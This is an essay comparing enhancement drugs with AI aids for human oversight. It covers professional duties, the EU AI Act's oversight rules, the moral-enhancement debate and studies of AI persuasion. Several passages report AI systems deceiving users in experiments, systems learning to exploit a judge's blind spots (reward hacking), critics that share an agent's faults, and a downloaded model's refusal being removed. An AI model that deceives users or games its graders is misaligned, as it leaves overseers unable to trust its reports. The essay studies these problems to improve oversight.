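In *Must the surgeon take the pill?*, Goold and Maslen (2014) conclude that the law is highly unlikely to oblige surgeons to treat their fatigue with drugs. *Prefrontal electrical stimulation in non-depressed reduces levels of reported negative affects*, a paper on brain stimulation, summarises two of their reasons, which are that English law strongly presumes a right to bodily integrity and treats a negligent failure to act less severely than a negligent act. Santoni de Sio and colleagues add that Goold and Maslen doubted whether current drugs were effective and safe enough, but accepted that a better drug could change their conclusion.

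An injured patient would also have to prove that the drug would have prevented the injury. In *Obliging Surgeons to Enhance*, Goold and Maslen (2014) consider this almost impossible. Suppose that tired surgeons make a certain mistake in 3 operations out of 100, and the drug would reduce this to 2. The chance that it would have prevented a particular patient's injury is one in three. English civil courts normally require her to show that this was more likely than not, so she would lose. The drug would have to prevent more than half of the mistakes before she could win on statistics alone.

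An investigator can get much better evidence about what an unused AI aid would have done than about a pill that a surgeon didn't take. Paul misses 60 errors out of 100 when he works alone and 40 with the simple aid, so the aid would have caught one in three of the errors he missed. To check whether it would have caught a particular error, an investigator can run the program on the same report and see whether it flags the error. The claimant would still have to show that Paul would have believed the warning, and the company would have to have kept the old version of the program.

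Courts have occasionally required a precaution before a whole profession adopted it. In 1974, the Supreme Court of Washington State held two eye doctors liable for not giving a young patient a simple, harmless test for glaucoma, although their profession did not expect the test at her age. In 1990, an appeal court in Washington, DC, upheld a verdict against a hospital that had not supplied a carbon dioxide monitor, which can warn an anaesthetist that a breathing tube is in the wrong place. English courts give doctors more protection. They ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, and whether that opinion has a logical basis. An English doctor could therefore refuse an AI aid as long as other responsible doctors had good reasons to refuse it.

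### Employers, armies and compulsion

People can come under pressure to enhance themselves long before a court requires it. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* quotes a report by the Academy of Medical Sciences and other bodies suggesting that the public might one day demand enhancement in jobs such as surgery and air traffic control. Informal pressure is harder to regulate. Justice Everywhere's *Just do(pe) it?* (2025) describes universities where researchers who become more productive only face higher expectations, so taking drugs looks like a way to keep up even though nobody has ordered them to.

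The armed forces are the hardest case for consent. The US Air Force has approved modafinil for its pilots. Approval is not an order, but a pilot who can refuse only by giving up a mission may not feel free to refuse. Erler and Müller think safety is a more difficult issue wherever people are pressured to use a device, especially in the military, where superiors expect obedience. A commander could reply that a pilot who falls asleep endangers the crew and that no rested replacement is available in the air, but the commander also decides how long the missions last. A hospital or air force whose own schedules create the emergency should change them before it asks anyone to take a drug.

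Erler and Müller find compulsion less troubling when the device stays outside the body. They imagine an employer who makes her staff wear headsets that measure brain activity, to monitor and improve their concentration. A compulsory brain implant could violate the right to bodily integrity, but a compulsory headset arguably resembles the training courses that employers already require. They contrast the headset with an implant, but a drug also enters the body and so seems to belong with the implant.

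Erler and Müller still have reservations about headsets that monitor attention. They doubt that this monitoring must violate privacy, since a teacher may already call out pupils who are obviously distracted. They think the feeling of being watched or patronised may be a better reason to object. Pressure to concentrate all day could also infringe cognitive liberty, meaning freedom from unwanted interference with one's neural processes, if people have a right to let their minds wander occasionally at work. They also warn against rewarding or punishing staff based on readings that may be inaccurate.

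### May a professional refuse an AI aid?

The main objection to a compulsory drug doesn't apply to an AI critic that displays a list of possible errors, because the critic doesn't enter Paul's body or read his brain. His company can therefore ask him to use it, much as it might ask him to attend a course. Privacy still matters, because the software may record which warnings he dismisses, how long he spends on each page and when he changes his mind. The company needs some of this information to find out whether the aid works, but it has less reason to share it with whoever sets his pay.

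Cognitive liberty gives Paul little reason to refuse to read the list, which interferes with his thinking no more than a colleague's memo would. But if his employer required him to accept what is on the list, it would be replacing his judgment instead of improving it, and would lose the independent check it pays him for. People who are obliged to use an aid should therefore have to consider its output, but be free to reject it if they have a reason.

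Even this limited duty needs evidence that the aid makes people like Paul more accurate at work like his. The research lists in Recchia and colleagues' experiment did not make the freelancers more accurate, so an employer would have had no good reason to require them. In the Norwegian colonoscopy study, inexperienced doctors improved with the software but experienced ones did not. If that were the only evidence, a hospital would have a good case for requiring only its newer doctors to use the software. The hospital should also weigh the harm an aid does by misleading people or eroding their skill, and consider whether a second human reader would do as well.

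The case for obliging judges to use an aid is weaker. *Nootropical law*, a legal column by Bestgen, includes them among the professionals whom the public might one day expect to take a pill, as it already expects professionals to stay politically neutral or submit to supervision. But it is hard to show that an aid makes a judge more accurate, because in many cases no one can check the verdict against the truth. A government that chose the aid could also influence the courts through it. Official guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in 2025, permits AI as a secondary tool but does not require it, and holds judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their own names.

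A client can reasonably expect his lawyer to use a program that reliably finds relevant precedents if competent colleagues use it and it keeps his papers confidential. If he tells her not to put his papers into it, she has a good reason not to use it.

### Blame for following an aid, or ignoring it

In June 2025, the High Court in London considered two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist. In one, a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI. The court said that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them.

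This is a reasonable demand of a lawyer, who can look up a case in minutes. But an overseer may need days to check whether a critic is right about a statistical model, or may lack the expertise to check at all. It would be unfair to blame Paul for failing to do what nobody in his position could have done. If the company knew he couldn't check the critic, it bears most of the responsibility.

Employers can also distort people's judgment by blaming them for only one kind of mistake. Suppose Paul and the critic software disagree about ten reports in a year, and Paul is right about six. If he follows his own judgment, he makes four mistakes, and if he always defers, he makes six. But if his manager makes him explain only the mistakes that come from overruling the software, he has four to explain when he follows his own judgment and none when he defers. He would be safer always agreeing with the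 software, even though that would lead to two more mistakes a year.

A fairer manager would judge Paul by what he knew and did at the time, not by whether the warning turned out to be true. Paul was careless if he ignored a warning from a usually reliable critic without reading it, but he did his job if he investigated the warning and rejected it for a good reason.

Having the aid also increases what other people can expect of Paul. He may now be responsible for catching errors he could never have found alone. *Cognitive Enhancement, Hyperagency, and Responsibility Explosion* (Gordon, 2024) considers the worry that enhancement could make people's lives worse by giving them too many responsibilities, and concludes that this isn't a good reason to resist enhancement. Whether the added responsibility makes Paul's life worse depends largely on his employer. If the company expects him to catch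 80 errors instead of 60 once he has the better aid, it should also give him time to investigate the extra warnings.

### What the EU requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act directly regulates oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for listed uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. A program that writes research reports for a company would usually fall outside this class, so the Act would probably not cover Paul's work.

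The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official text consolidated in July 2026, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
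- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

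The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

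Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not oblige anyone to use an AI aid for oversight, nor does it clearly give employees a right to refuse one, because it governs what developers must build their systems to allow. But if the aid is itself a high-risk system, such as one that advises on asylum claims, an employer who ordered staff to always accept its advice would defeat the purpose of letting them override it.

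Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for making only the developer responsible for enabling awareness of that bias, although over-reliance happens in the deployer's organisation and depends partly on working conditions there. Article 14 would also be hard to enforce, because proving that an official relied too much on a system would often require establishing what the right decision was, and in many cases nobody can. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of over-reliance instead of only requiring awareness.

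Simply knowing that an AI can be wrong may not help people much. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study knew that the AI was sometimes wrong, but still grew more confident in its wrong answers. A regulator would learn more from testing how often overseers catch planted errors than from checking that the screen shows a warning.

### A duty to keep one's own skill

An overseer who can no longer judge a report without the software has the power to overrule it but no good basis for doing so. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the European Parliament warned while the Act was being prepared that people who rely on AI miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills. Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to preserve those skills, though a deployer's duty to choose competent overseers could arguably include doing so.

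Such a duty would oblige Paul to practise without the aid and to let the company test him. It resembles the compulsory courses that professionals already attend, but practising on real work can harm other people. If Paul reviewed a tenth of the reports alone, he would catch about 4 of their 10 errors instead of 6, so two more errors a year would get through. In the earlier example, the number of errors he caught with the aid fell from 60 to about 53 as his skill eroded. Missing two more errors to avoid missing seven would be worthwhile if that much practice were enough to maintain his skill.

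The company may be able to avoid even that drawback. Paul could review a report alone, record his verdict, and only then see the software's results. He would get his practice, and the people who rely on the report would still benefit from the aid. This takes longer, so the company would have to allow time for it.

A doctor cannot always work in this order, because a polyp she misses during a colonoscopy may be out of reach by the time the software marks it. She could practise on recorded examinations instead, and use the software with patients.

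## Should better judgment come before greater ability?

Paul's company can reasonably require him to use an AI aid because he aims to find errors. Someone with worse aims could use the same aid to pursue them. In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that this kind of risk is a reason not to enhance people's thinking unless they also become morally better. They extended the argument in their 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*. Savulescu otherwise defends enhancement, so the objection isn't bioconservative.

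Persson and Savulescu use "moral enhancement" to mean strengthening people's moral dispositions, mainly altruism and a sense of justice. Parents and schools already try to do this, but Persson and Savulescu doubt that education is enough. They want scientists to look for drugs or genetic changes that would do more.

### Persson and Savulescu's argument

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the five steps of the 2008 argument, which run roughly as follows:

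1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress allows ever smaller groups to kill millions of people, for example with biological weapons, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress.
3. In a population as large as the Earth's, a few people are bound to want to do this, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. No existing method of moral enhancement could prevent it, and none is likely to soon.
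5. Scientific progress is therefore bad in one respect, and cognitive enhancement makes it worse in that respect, until someone finds an effective method of moral enhancement.

They add that if anyone does develop a safe and effective method, its use should be compulsory.

Some invented figures show how the steps fit together. Suppose one person in ten million wants to kill as many people as possible. In a population of eight billion, that is 800 people. If one person in a thousand has the skill to make a suitable weapon, and the 800 are as skilled as everyone else, we should expect about one of them to be able to make one. If better tools raise the share of capable people to one in a hundred, we should expect eight. Moral enhancement would then have to change the minds of nine-tenths of the 800 just to return the danger to its original level.

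Harris calls the first step "manifestly absurd". On Christmas Day 2009, a passenger named Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people, and so probably saved hundreds of lives in moments. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that such opportunities are rare because somebody else must first put the lives in danger, whereas most drivers could drive into a crowd any day. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes a single card.

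Persson and Savulescu seem right about what one person acting alone can do. But far more people work to prevent disasters than to cause them, so the small help a tool gives each of them could together outweigh the help it gives a few killers. Another of Harris's examples, the eradication of smallpox, supports this. Persson and Savulescu reply that spreading the disease would be quicker than the worldwide programme against it, which took ten years, but that programme did eradicate it.

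The second step is weak if it is about existing drugs, because their effects are small. But Persson and Savulescu don't rely on drugs alone. The Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes their warning that "cognitive enhancement by traditional means alone" might soon enable one person to destroy all life. If traditional means such as education can add to the danger, so can AI that speeds up research.

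Persson and Savulescu say they don't want the fifth step to put cognitive enhancement on hold, because scientists may need it to discover methods of moral enhancement in time. They ask why we can't pursue both. But they speculate that technological progress has been bad overall since about the middle of the twentieth century, when nuclear weapons made it possible to end all worthwhile life on Earth, and that this will remain so until people can handle such power responsibly.

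The wider version of the argument applies even when nobody intends harm. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, explain that human morality evolved to help small groups cooperate. People therefore care more about relatives than strangers, more about an identifiable victim than a statistic, and more about next year than next century, so they may let the climate warm. Persson and Savulescu call their proposal "cautious" because they expect biomedical methods to work alongside social reform, not replace it.

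### Would slower science be safer?

Persson and Savulescu compare scientific progress to a lottery that offers a 2% chance of a small gain and a 1% chance of losing everything. They think only someone "almost crazy" would enter it. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, objects that the gain is small only for people who already live well. Someone whose crops keep failing, or who has an incurable disease, could gain a great deal.

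Fenton adds that refusing to enhance people is also risky. If we need cleverer scientists and politicians to stop climate change, doing without them could destroy us. Persson and Savulescu replied in 2011 that even a very slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. But this applies equally to catastrophes that faster science might prevent. To know whether it favors enhancement, we would have to estimate how much enhancement raises the risk of some catastrophes and lowers the risk of others, and their argument includes no such estimate.

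Moral enhancement also depends on scientific progress, so slowing science would delay it too. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose giving cognitive enhancements first, under regulation, to researchers working on moral enhancement. Once those researchers had found a safe and effective method, anyone else who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept moral enhancement as well. This would work only if the researchers were trustworthy and nobody could get the enhancements outside this scheme. A government might be able to control access to a brain implant, but it could hardly do so with software that people can copy.

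### Can cognitive and moral improvement be separated?

Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, question whether we could pursue cognitive and moral enhancement separately. They argue that thinking well involves more than accumulating knowledge. In one of their examples, a man named Derek memorises sports statistics until his relationships collapse and he can't make everyday decisions. He knows many facts, but his thinking is defective because he lacks wisdom. Wisdom is also a moral good, they argue, and most philosophers who write about it consider it incompatible with wickedness. Enhancing someone's mind in the full sense would therefore make them morally better too.

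This doesn't remove the danger. A poisoner needs a good memory and steady concentration, which a drug could supply, but doesn't need wisdom. If Carter and Gordon reply that such a drug isn't a full cognitive enhancement, Persson and Savulescu can restate their argument so that it applies to drugs that improve memory and concentration.

Carter and Gordon argue more convincingly that moral improvement depends on thinking. To be angry at an injustice, a person has to judge that someone has done wrong, and the anger is misplaced if the judgment is mistaken. Harris makes a similar point about racism, which usually rests on false beliefs that evidence and education can correct. So a tool that improves reasoning can sometimes make people behave better.

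Carter and Gordon recommend asking what else an enhancement will do, whether it will lead people to treat one another better or worse, and whether it makes destructive technology more likely, instead of asking whether it is cognitive or moral. These are also the right questions to ask about an AI aid.

### The power to make people moral

Moral enhancement would prevent terrorism only if terrorists received it, and they are unlikely to volunteer. Sparrow (2014) concludes in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* that it would have to be universal and compulsory, perhaps delivered through drugs in the drinking water. The state would also have to decide which traits make a person good. Even greater altruism is not always an improvement, since a more compassionate judge might acquit someone who is plainly guilty.

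Savulescu and Persson defend an imaginary "God machine" that would intervene only when someone was about to decide to do something atrocious. They argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims would justify the freedom it did take away. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, replies that a slave with a kindly master who never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he chose. He also thinks a government would find it easier to make its citizens docile than good. Before trusting a government with such a technology, we would need institutions strong enough to prevent its abuse, and a society with such institutions might be able to deal with climate change and terrorism without the technology.

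This objection is strong against compulsory drugs but much weaker against AI aids. Like Kass, Sparrow contrasts drugs with teaching, and an AI aid that gives reasons is closer to teaching. People can also ignore the aid, though for that reason it won't reform anyone who wants to do harm.

### The case for building reasoning tools early

Some people who work on AI make a similar argument about which abilities should come first. Elicit's chief executive asks how our ability to understand and steer the world can grow faster than our ability to act in it, disrupt it and destroy it. He suggests that once AI begins to automate AI research, people might have only six to twelve months before it far surpasses them. He wants better reasoning tools to be widely used by then, but says he doesn't know whether they will be.

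*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes AI that helps people understand and predict the world from AI that helps them build new technology. (Epistemics here means the ways people work out what is true.) The essay tentatively favours advancing understanding first, because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands.

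However, developers can train AI more easily to build things than to judge their consequences. An engineer soon finds out whether a robot can walk, but it may take years to learn whether a policy for robots was wise, and political bias can distort the verdict. Forethought recommends deliberately working on judgment, for example by finding out which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when they can't check the answer. Research on debate is partly an attempt to do this.

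Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) suggests that it may be a mistake to wait until reasoning tools are cheap to build. As AI takes over more research and development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong ones quickly, and if many capabilities arrive close together, their order could matter a great deal. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* argues that early gains or losses could compound, because people who reason well are better at recognising which tools to trust, while people who reason badly may choose tools that mislead them further.

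This argument closely resembles Persson and Savulescu's. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* quotes them as saying that moral enhancement must balance "the expansion of our powers of action". Yet Elicit's talk and Forethought's 2026 essay on building these tools do not mention the enhancement debate, and the earlier work that the 2024 essay lists is about forecasting and persuasion. The two groups seem to have developed similar arguments independently. A few works on enhancement do make the connection explicitly. For example, Gordon and Ragonese list a Socratic AI among possible means of moral enhancement.

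Persson and Savulescu's original argument and Forethought's 2024 essay differ over what causes disasters. Persson and Savulescu focus mainly on malice, although they accept that negligence and incompetence are dangerous too. Forethought's essay attributes most of the risk of extinction to "unforced errors" by powerful people who don't want extinction. Its author estimates that the chance of an AI takeover would fall by more than half if people had well-calibrated beliefs about the risk.

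The remedy depends on who is right. Better judgment could stop a minister from approving a dangerous technology by mistake, but it would only help a terrorist choose a more effective plan. Climate change involves both judgment and motive, since people may understand the risk and still prefer that others bear the cost of reducing it.

### One assistant, two users

Both arguments assume that we can improve one capacity without improving the dangerous one just as much. An assistant that finds weaknesses in arguments is a good test of this assumption because it seems to aid only judgment.

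Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide and submits a study in which farm workers who used it stayed healthy. A regulator gives the study to the assistant, which points out that the study omits the workers who quit halfway through. The regulator asks for their records, finds that many quit because they felt ill, and refuses approval.

The company has also hired a propagandist to defend the pesticide in the newspapers. He runs his draft through the same assistant, which finds the same gap, and he deletes the sentence that would have led readers to notice it. The assistant has improved his judgment about his argument just as it improved the regulator's, and he has used that judgment to deceive people.

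Any aid to judgment could probably help someone pursue a bad end. People choose means as well as ends, so a tool that helps them judge means will serve the ends they already have. Even a tool that only checks whether a cited study exists would save the propagandist from an embarrassing mistake. A Socratic assistant might lead him to question his work, but he is as unlikely to ask for that as Sparrow's terrorist is to volunteer for moral enhancement.

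The assistant may nevertheless help the regulator more, because she can use it to get closer to the truth. The propagandist can use it to hide the missing workers, but he can't make the pesticide safe, and a reader with a similar assistant might discover what he left out. Other reasoning tools give well-meaning users less of an advantage. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a service that would provide expert-level forecasts on demand. A forecast of where an epidemic will spread is as accurate for someone who wants to spread it as for a health ministry.

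### Design choices that favour better ends

Developers can measure whether a tool helps true claims more than false ones. Forethought proposes comparing how well an AI can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything. Researchers could make the same comparison for the assistant by asking writers to defend true and false claims, giving the assistant to the writers, the readers or both, and counting how many claims of each kind the readers believe. The table shows invented results.

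| Who has the assistant | True claims believed | False claims believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Writers only | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| Readers only | 65% | 25% | 40 points |
| Both | 75% | 35% | 40 points |

When only the writers have the assistant, readers believe more true claims than before, but they become worse at telling true claims from false ones. A developer who tested only whether the assistant improved people's arguments would miss this. Results like these would be a reason to build the assistant into web browsers and news sites before selling it to public relations firms.

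Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a tool that would highlight for readers sentences that are persuasive but misleading or that misrepresent the work they cite. A propagandist could keep revising his article until the tool highlighted nothing. He would have to remove most of what was misleading if the tool were very accurate, but if it consistently missed certain kinds of misleading sentences, he would learn to use those. Developers could limit how many drafts one person may test, though this would also hinder some honest writers.

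Ordinary users can unintentionally misuse the assistant by running it only on arguments they dislike. The speculative fiction *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* raises the possibility that AI could help people preserve false beliefs indefinitely. The assistant could reduce this risk by also examining the user's own view, unless she tells it not to.

Who builds the assistant matters too. Forethought warns of "trust lock-in", in which people trust an early tool so widely that they keep using it after better ones appear, perhaps because it recommends itself. A pesticide company could also pay a developer to make the assistant less critical of the company's studies. Forethought therefore wants independent groups to be able to inspect how these tools work, and prefers developers whose incentives match the public interest. If such developers lack the money to build their own tools, they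 could evaluate other people's.

Building early is risky because the first tool to win people's trust may not be a good one. Forethought replies that some tool will come first anyway. It also points out that making a good misinformation tracker now takes editorial judgment and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Once AI can do most of that work, a propagandist with enough computing power could build a convincing imitation.

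None of this would do much about the 800 people in the earlier example who want to kill as many others as possible. The assistant could refuse to look for flaws in a plan for a biological weapon, but if its developer let anyone download and modify it, someone could remove the refusal. If an assistant is capable enough to correct a weapon-maker's mistakes, it would be safer to let inspectors examine it without giving everyone a copy they can alter.

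## Where does the comparison between drugs and AI aids fail?

An AI aid can be used to mislead other people, but it can also mislead its own user by arguing for something false. A stimulant might make a regulator overconfident, but it can't convince her that a particular pesticide is safe. AI aids may also share the faults of the systems they help to check, and a company can change an aid overnight. Finally, the alternative to a person with an AI aid is often an AI working alone, rather than an unaided person as in the case of drugs.

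### An aid that argues for a falsehood

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared an AI persuader with human ones in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Their main experiment had 1,242 participants. Some took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and were rewarded for accuracy. Others earned money by persuading a quiz taker, over live chat, to choose a particular answer, which was often wrong. In another group, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade the quiz takers instead. Quiz takers in both groups knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

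When Claude argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% when a human argued for it. For right answers, the figures were 89% with Claude and 85% with a human. These figures include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway, but Claude's deception did make people less accurate than those who took the quiz alone. Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on.

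AI can also change beliefs that matter more to people than quiz answers. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, the AI was a version of GPT-4o without safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for it and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects (a rise of 11.9 and a fall of 12.9). In both experiments, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it.

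The effect depended heavily on how the AI was set up. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against one still lowered belief by 11. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and people believed them less afterward. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Even when limited to accurate arguments, GPT-4o misled some people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so a developer can't make an aid safe just by checking each statement separately.

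The AI models in these experiments were instructed to mislead, unlike an ordinary adviser, but an adviser can also become less accurate without anyone intending it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, but this also made some of them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product of supplying so much information. A developer who trains an adviser to be convincing could also make it less accurate without meaning to. The influence may extend beyond opinions, since *Artificial intelligence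 can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to an overseer's position. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four discussions, some people had an AI that always argued for the right answer and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, they came to follow the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the unreliable AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, though Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive.

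Overseers often get no such feedback, or get it long after approving the work. Even with feedback, people could not tell whether the AI was making honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. Overseers need to know which, because honest mistakes call for more checking, while deception is a reason to stop using the system.

These results weaken the argument that competent adults should be free to decide whether to use an enhancement. A student who sleeps badly on modafinil can notice and stop taking it, but a person who has come to believe something false usually has no sign that anything is wrong. The results also strengthen the version of the authenticity objection that concerns manipulation, which was a side issue in the debate about drugs.

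The argument that AI aids differ from drugs only in degree makes the salesman or the expert witness a better precedent than the drug, because it relies partly on a comparison with human advisers. One reason for it is that stimulants can also distort judgment, by making people overestimate their own performance. The other is that people have always had to deal with dishonest advisers, and in the quiz, paid humans misled people only about ten percentage points less often than Claude did. But the rules that govern salesmen and expert witnesses, such as penalties for false claims, have no counterpart in arguments about what a pill does to its user.

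### When a judge's mistakes become training

Developers often train an AI system by rewarding it for work that a judge approves. The system can then learn to exploit the judge's errors, even if nobody told it to deceive.

Suppose a batch of an agent's reports contains ten arithmetic errors and ten misleading choices of data. The judge spots nine of the arithmetic errors but only two of the misleading choices. Training discourages the arithmetic errors because the agent usually loses reward for them, while most of the misleading choices go unpunished. Once the arithmetic errors have disappeared, the judge catches two errors in ten, down from eleven in twenty. The judge is as good as before, but the remaining errors are the kind they usually miss. If misleading choices also make a report look more impressive, training may increase them.

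*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that a judge does more damage in training by approving a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one, because approval teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejection only withholds a reward. A critic that helps a judge reject bad work is therefore especially valuable. In the three model pairings where the critic helped, it cut the judge's rate of approving wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points.

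Replacing the human judge with an AI doesn't remove the problem, because a system can learn an AI judge's weaknesses too. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted, though this is his impression rather than a measurement.

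The nearest medical parallel is antibiotic resistance. An antibiotic kills the bacteria it works on, and the survivors multiply until the drug becomes less useful. This suggests that treatments whose targets adapt are nothing new, but the parallel is with treating infections, and a student's memory doesn't evolve resistance to methylphenidate. A 2010 trial that showed a stimulant worked is still good evidence, but a trial of an AI critic may lose its value once developers have used the critic in training.

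### Aids that share the system's faults

People who take a drug don't have to check its maker's work, but someone who uses an AI critic to oversee an AI agent may have to do something similar. The same company can supply both the critic and the agent, and may build them on the same model.

Suppose the agent drafts a long report with 100 errors, checks its work and corrects 80 of them. Paul then uses a critic to look for the remaining 20. The table compares three critics, each of which would catch 80 of the original 100 errors.

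| Critic | Caught among the 80 the agent corrected | Caught among the 20 it missed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its failures are unrelated to the agent's | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| It shares some of the agent's blind spots | 72 | 8 | 12 |
| It shares all of them | 80 | 0 | 20 |

A company that tested the critics on the agent's first drafts would rate them equally, although the last one is useless to Paul. To tell them apart, the company would have to test them on errors the agent had already missed.

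Some evidence of this problem comes from tools for auditing AI. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports an experiment on activation oracles, which are AI models trained to describe what is happening inside another model. Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues built one oracle on a model fixated on Italian food and another on a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss its own model's fixation but caught the other's. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also cites earlier evidence that AI judges favour their own output.

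When an AI critic shares faults with the system it checks, it is harder to argue that professionals have a duty to use it. The precedent for that duty was antiseptics. Carbolic acid has no common origin with the bacteria it kills, so evidence from one hospital was a good guide to the next. Tests of a critic show how well it checks a particular system, so a hospital that replaced the system would have to test the critic again.

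Two human reviewers who studied under the same professor may also overlook the same weakness in a method, and people still see value in the second review. AI differs only in degree here, but the difference can be very large, because copies of a model have identical training, while even close colleagues have had different lives. Paul's company could use a critic from another developer, which should help, though some blind spots would probably remain because developers train their models on much of the same text.

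### One provider, millions of users

A modafinil tablet contains the same drug at the same dose every month, and the manufacturer generally needs a regulator's approval before making an important change to it. A doctor can start a patient on a low dose and raise it gradually. An AI aid has no fixed dose, and its provider can change it for every user on the same day.

These changes can be large. Hackenburg and colleagues compared versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025, which were the same size and differed only in the later stages of training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. People who had found the older version reliable had little reason to suspect a change, because both versions had the same name.

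A request may also go to a model other than the one the user chose. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 diverted some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In one set of tests, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, but the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%.

Even a provider's published test results may change within a day. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it first reported a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the figure to 2% about three hours after the earliest archived copy of the announcement. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate.

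The case for letting informed adults take enhancement drugs assumes that what they learn about a drug will still be true when they take it. An AI aid, however, can change after someone agrees to use it, so consent to one version does not extend to the next. If Paul agreed to use an AI critic because it had done well in tests, his consent was informed only for as long as those tests described the version he was using.

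A single provider also makes people's errors coincide. Suppose 10,000 overseers each review one report a day, and each has a 1% chance of approving a dangerous one. If their mistakes are unrelated, they approve about 100 dangerous reports every day. If they all follow the same aid and err on the same days, they approve none on most days, but on about one day in 100 they approve 10,000. The average is the same, but a society that can cope with 100 failures a day might not survive 10,000 at once.

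This concentration of influence revives Sparrow's objection about the kindly master, which seemed weak against AI aids because users can ignore an AI adviser but not a drug in the water supply. A company that can quietly change the advice millions of people receive still has some of the master's power. Erler and Müller suggest that a seller might program an adviser to nudge users toward choices that benefit the seller or its business partners.

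A single drug can also harm many people in the same way, as thalidomide did. An AI developer can correct a fault for everyone at once, which is harder with tablets already in people's cupboards. Some AI providers also let customers choose a fixed version of a model. Jones and colleagues specified a dated version of GPT-4.5 for their experiment, although OpenAI has since retired that model. An employer that wanted lasting control could download a model and run it on its own computers.

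### Testing an aid and switching it off

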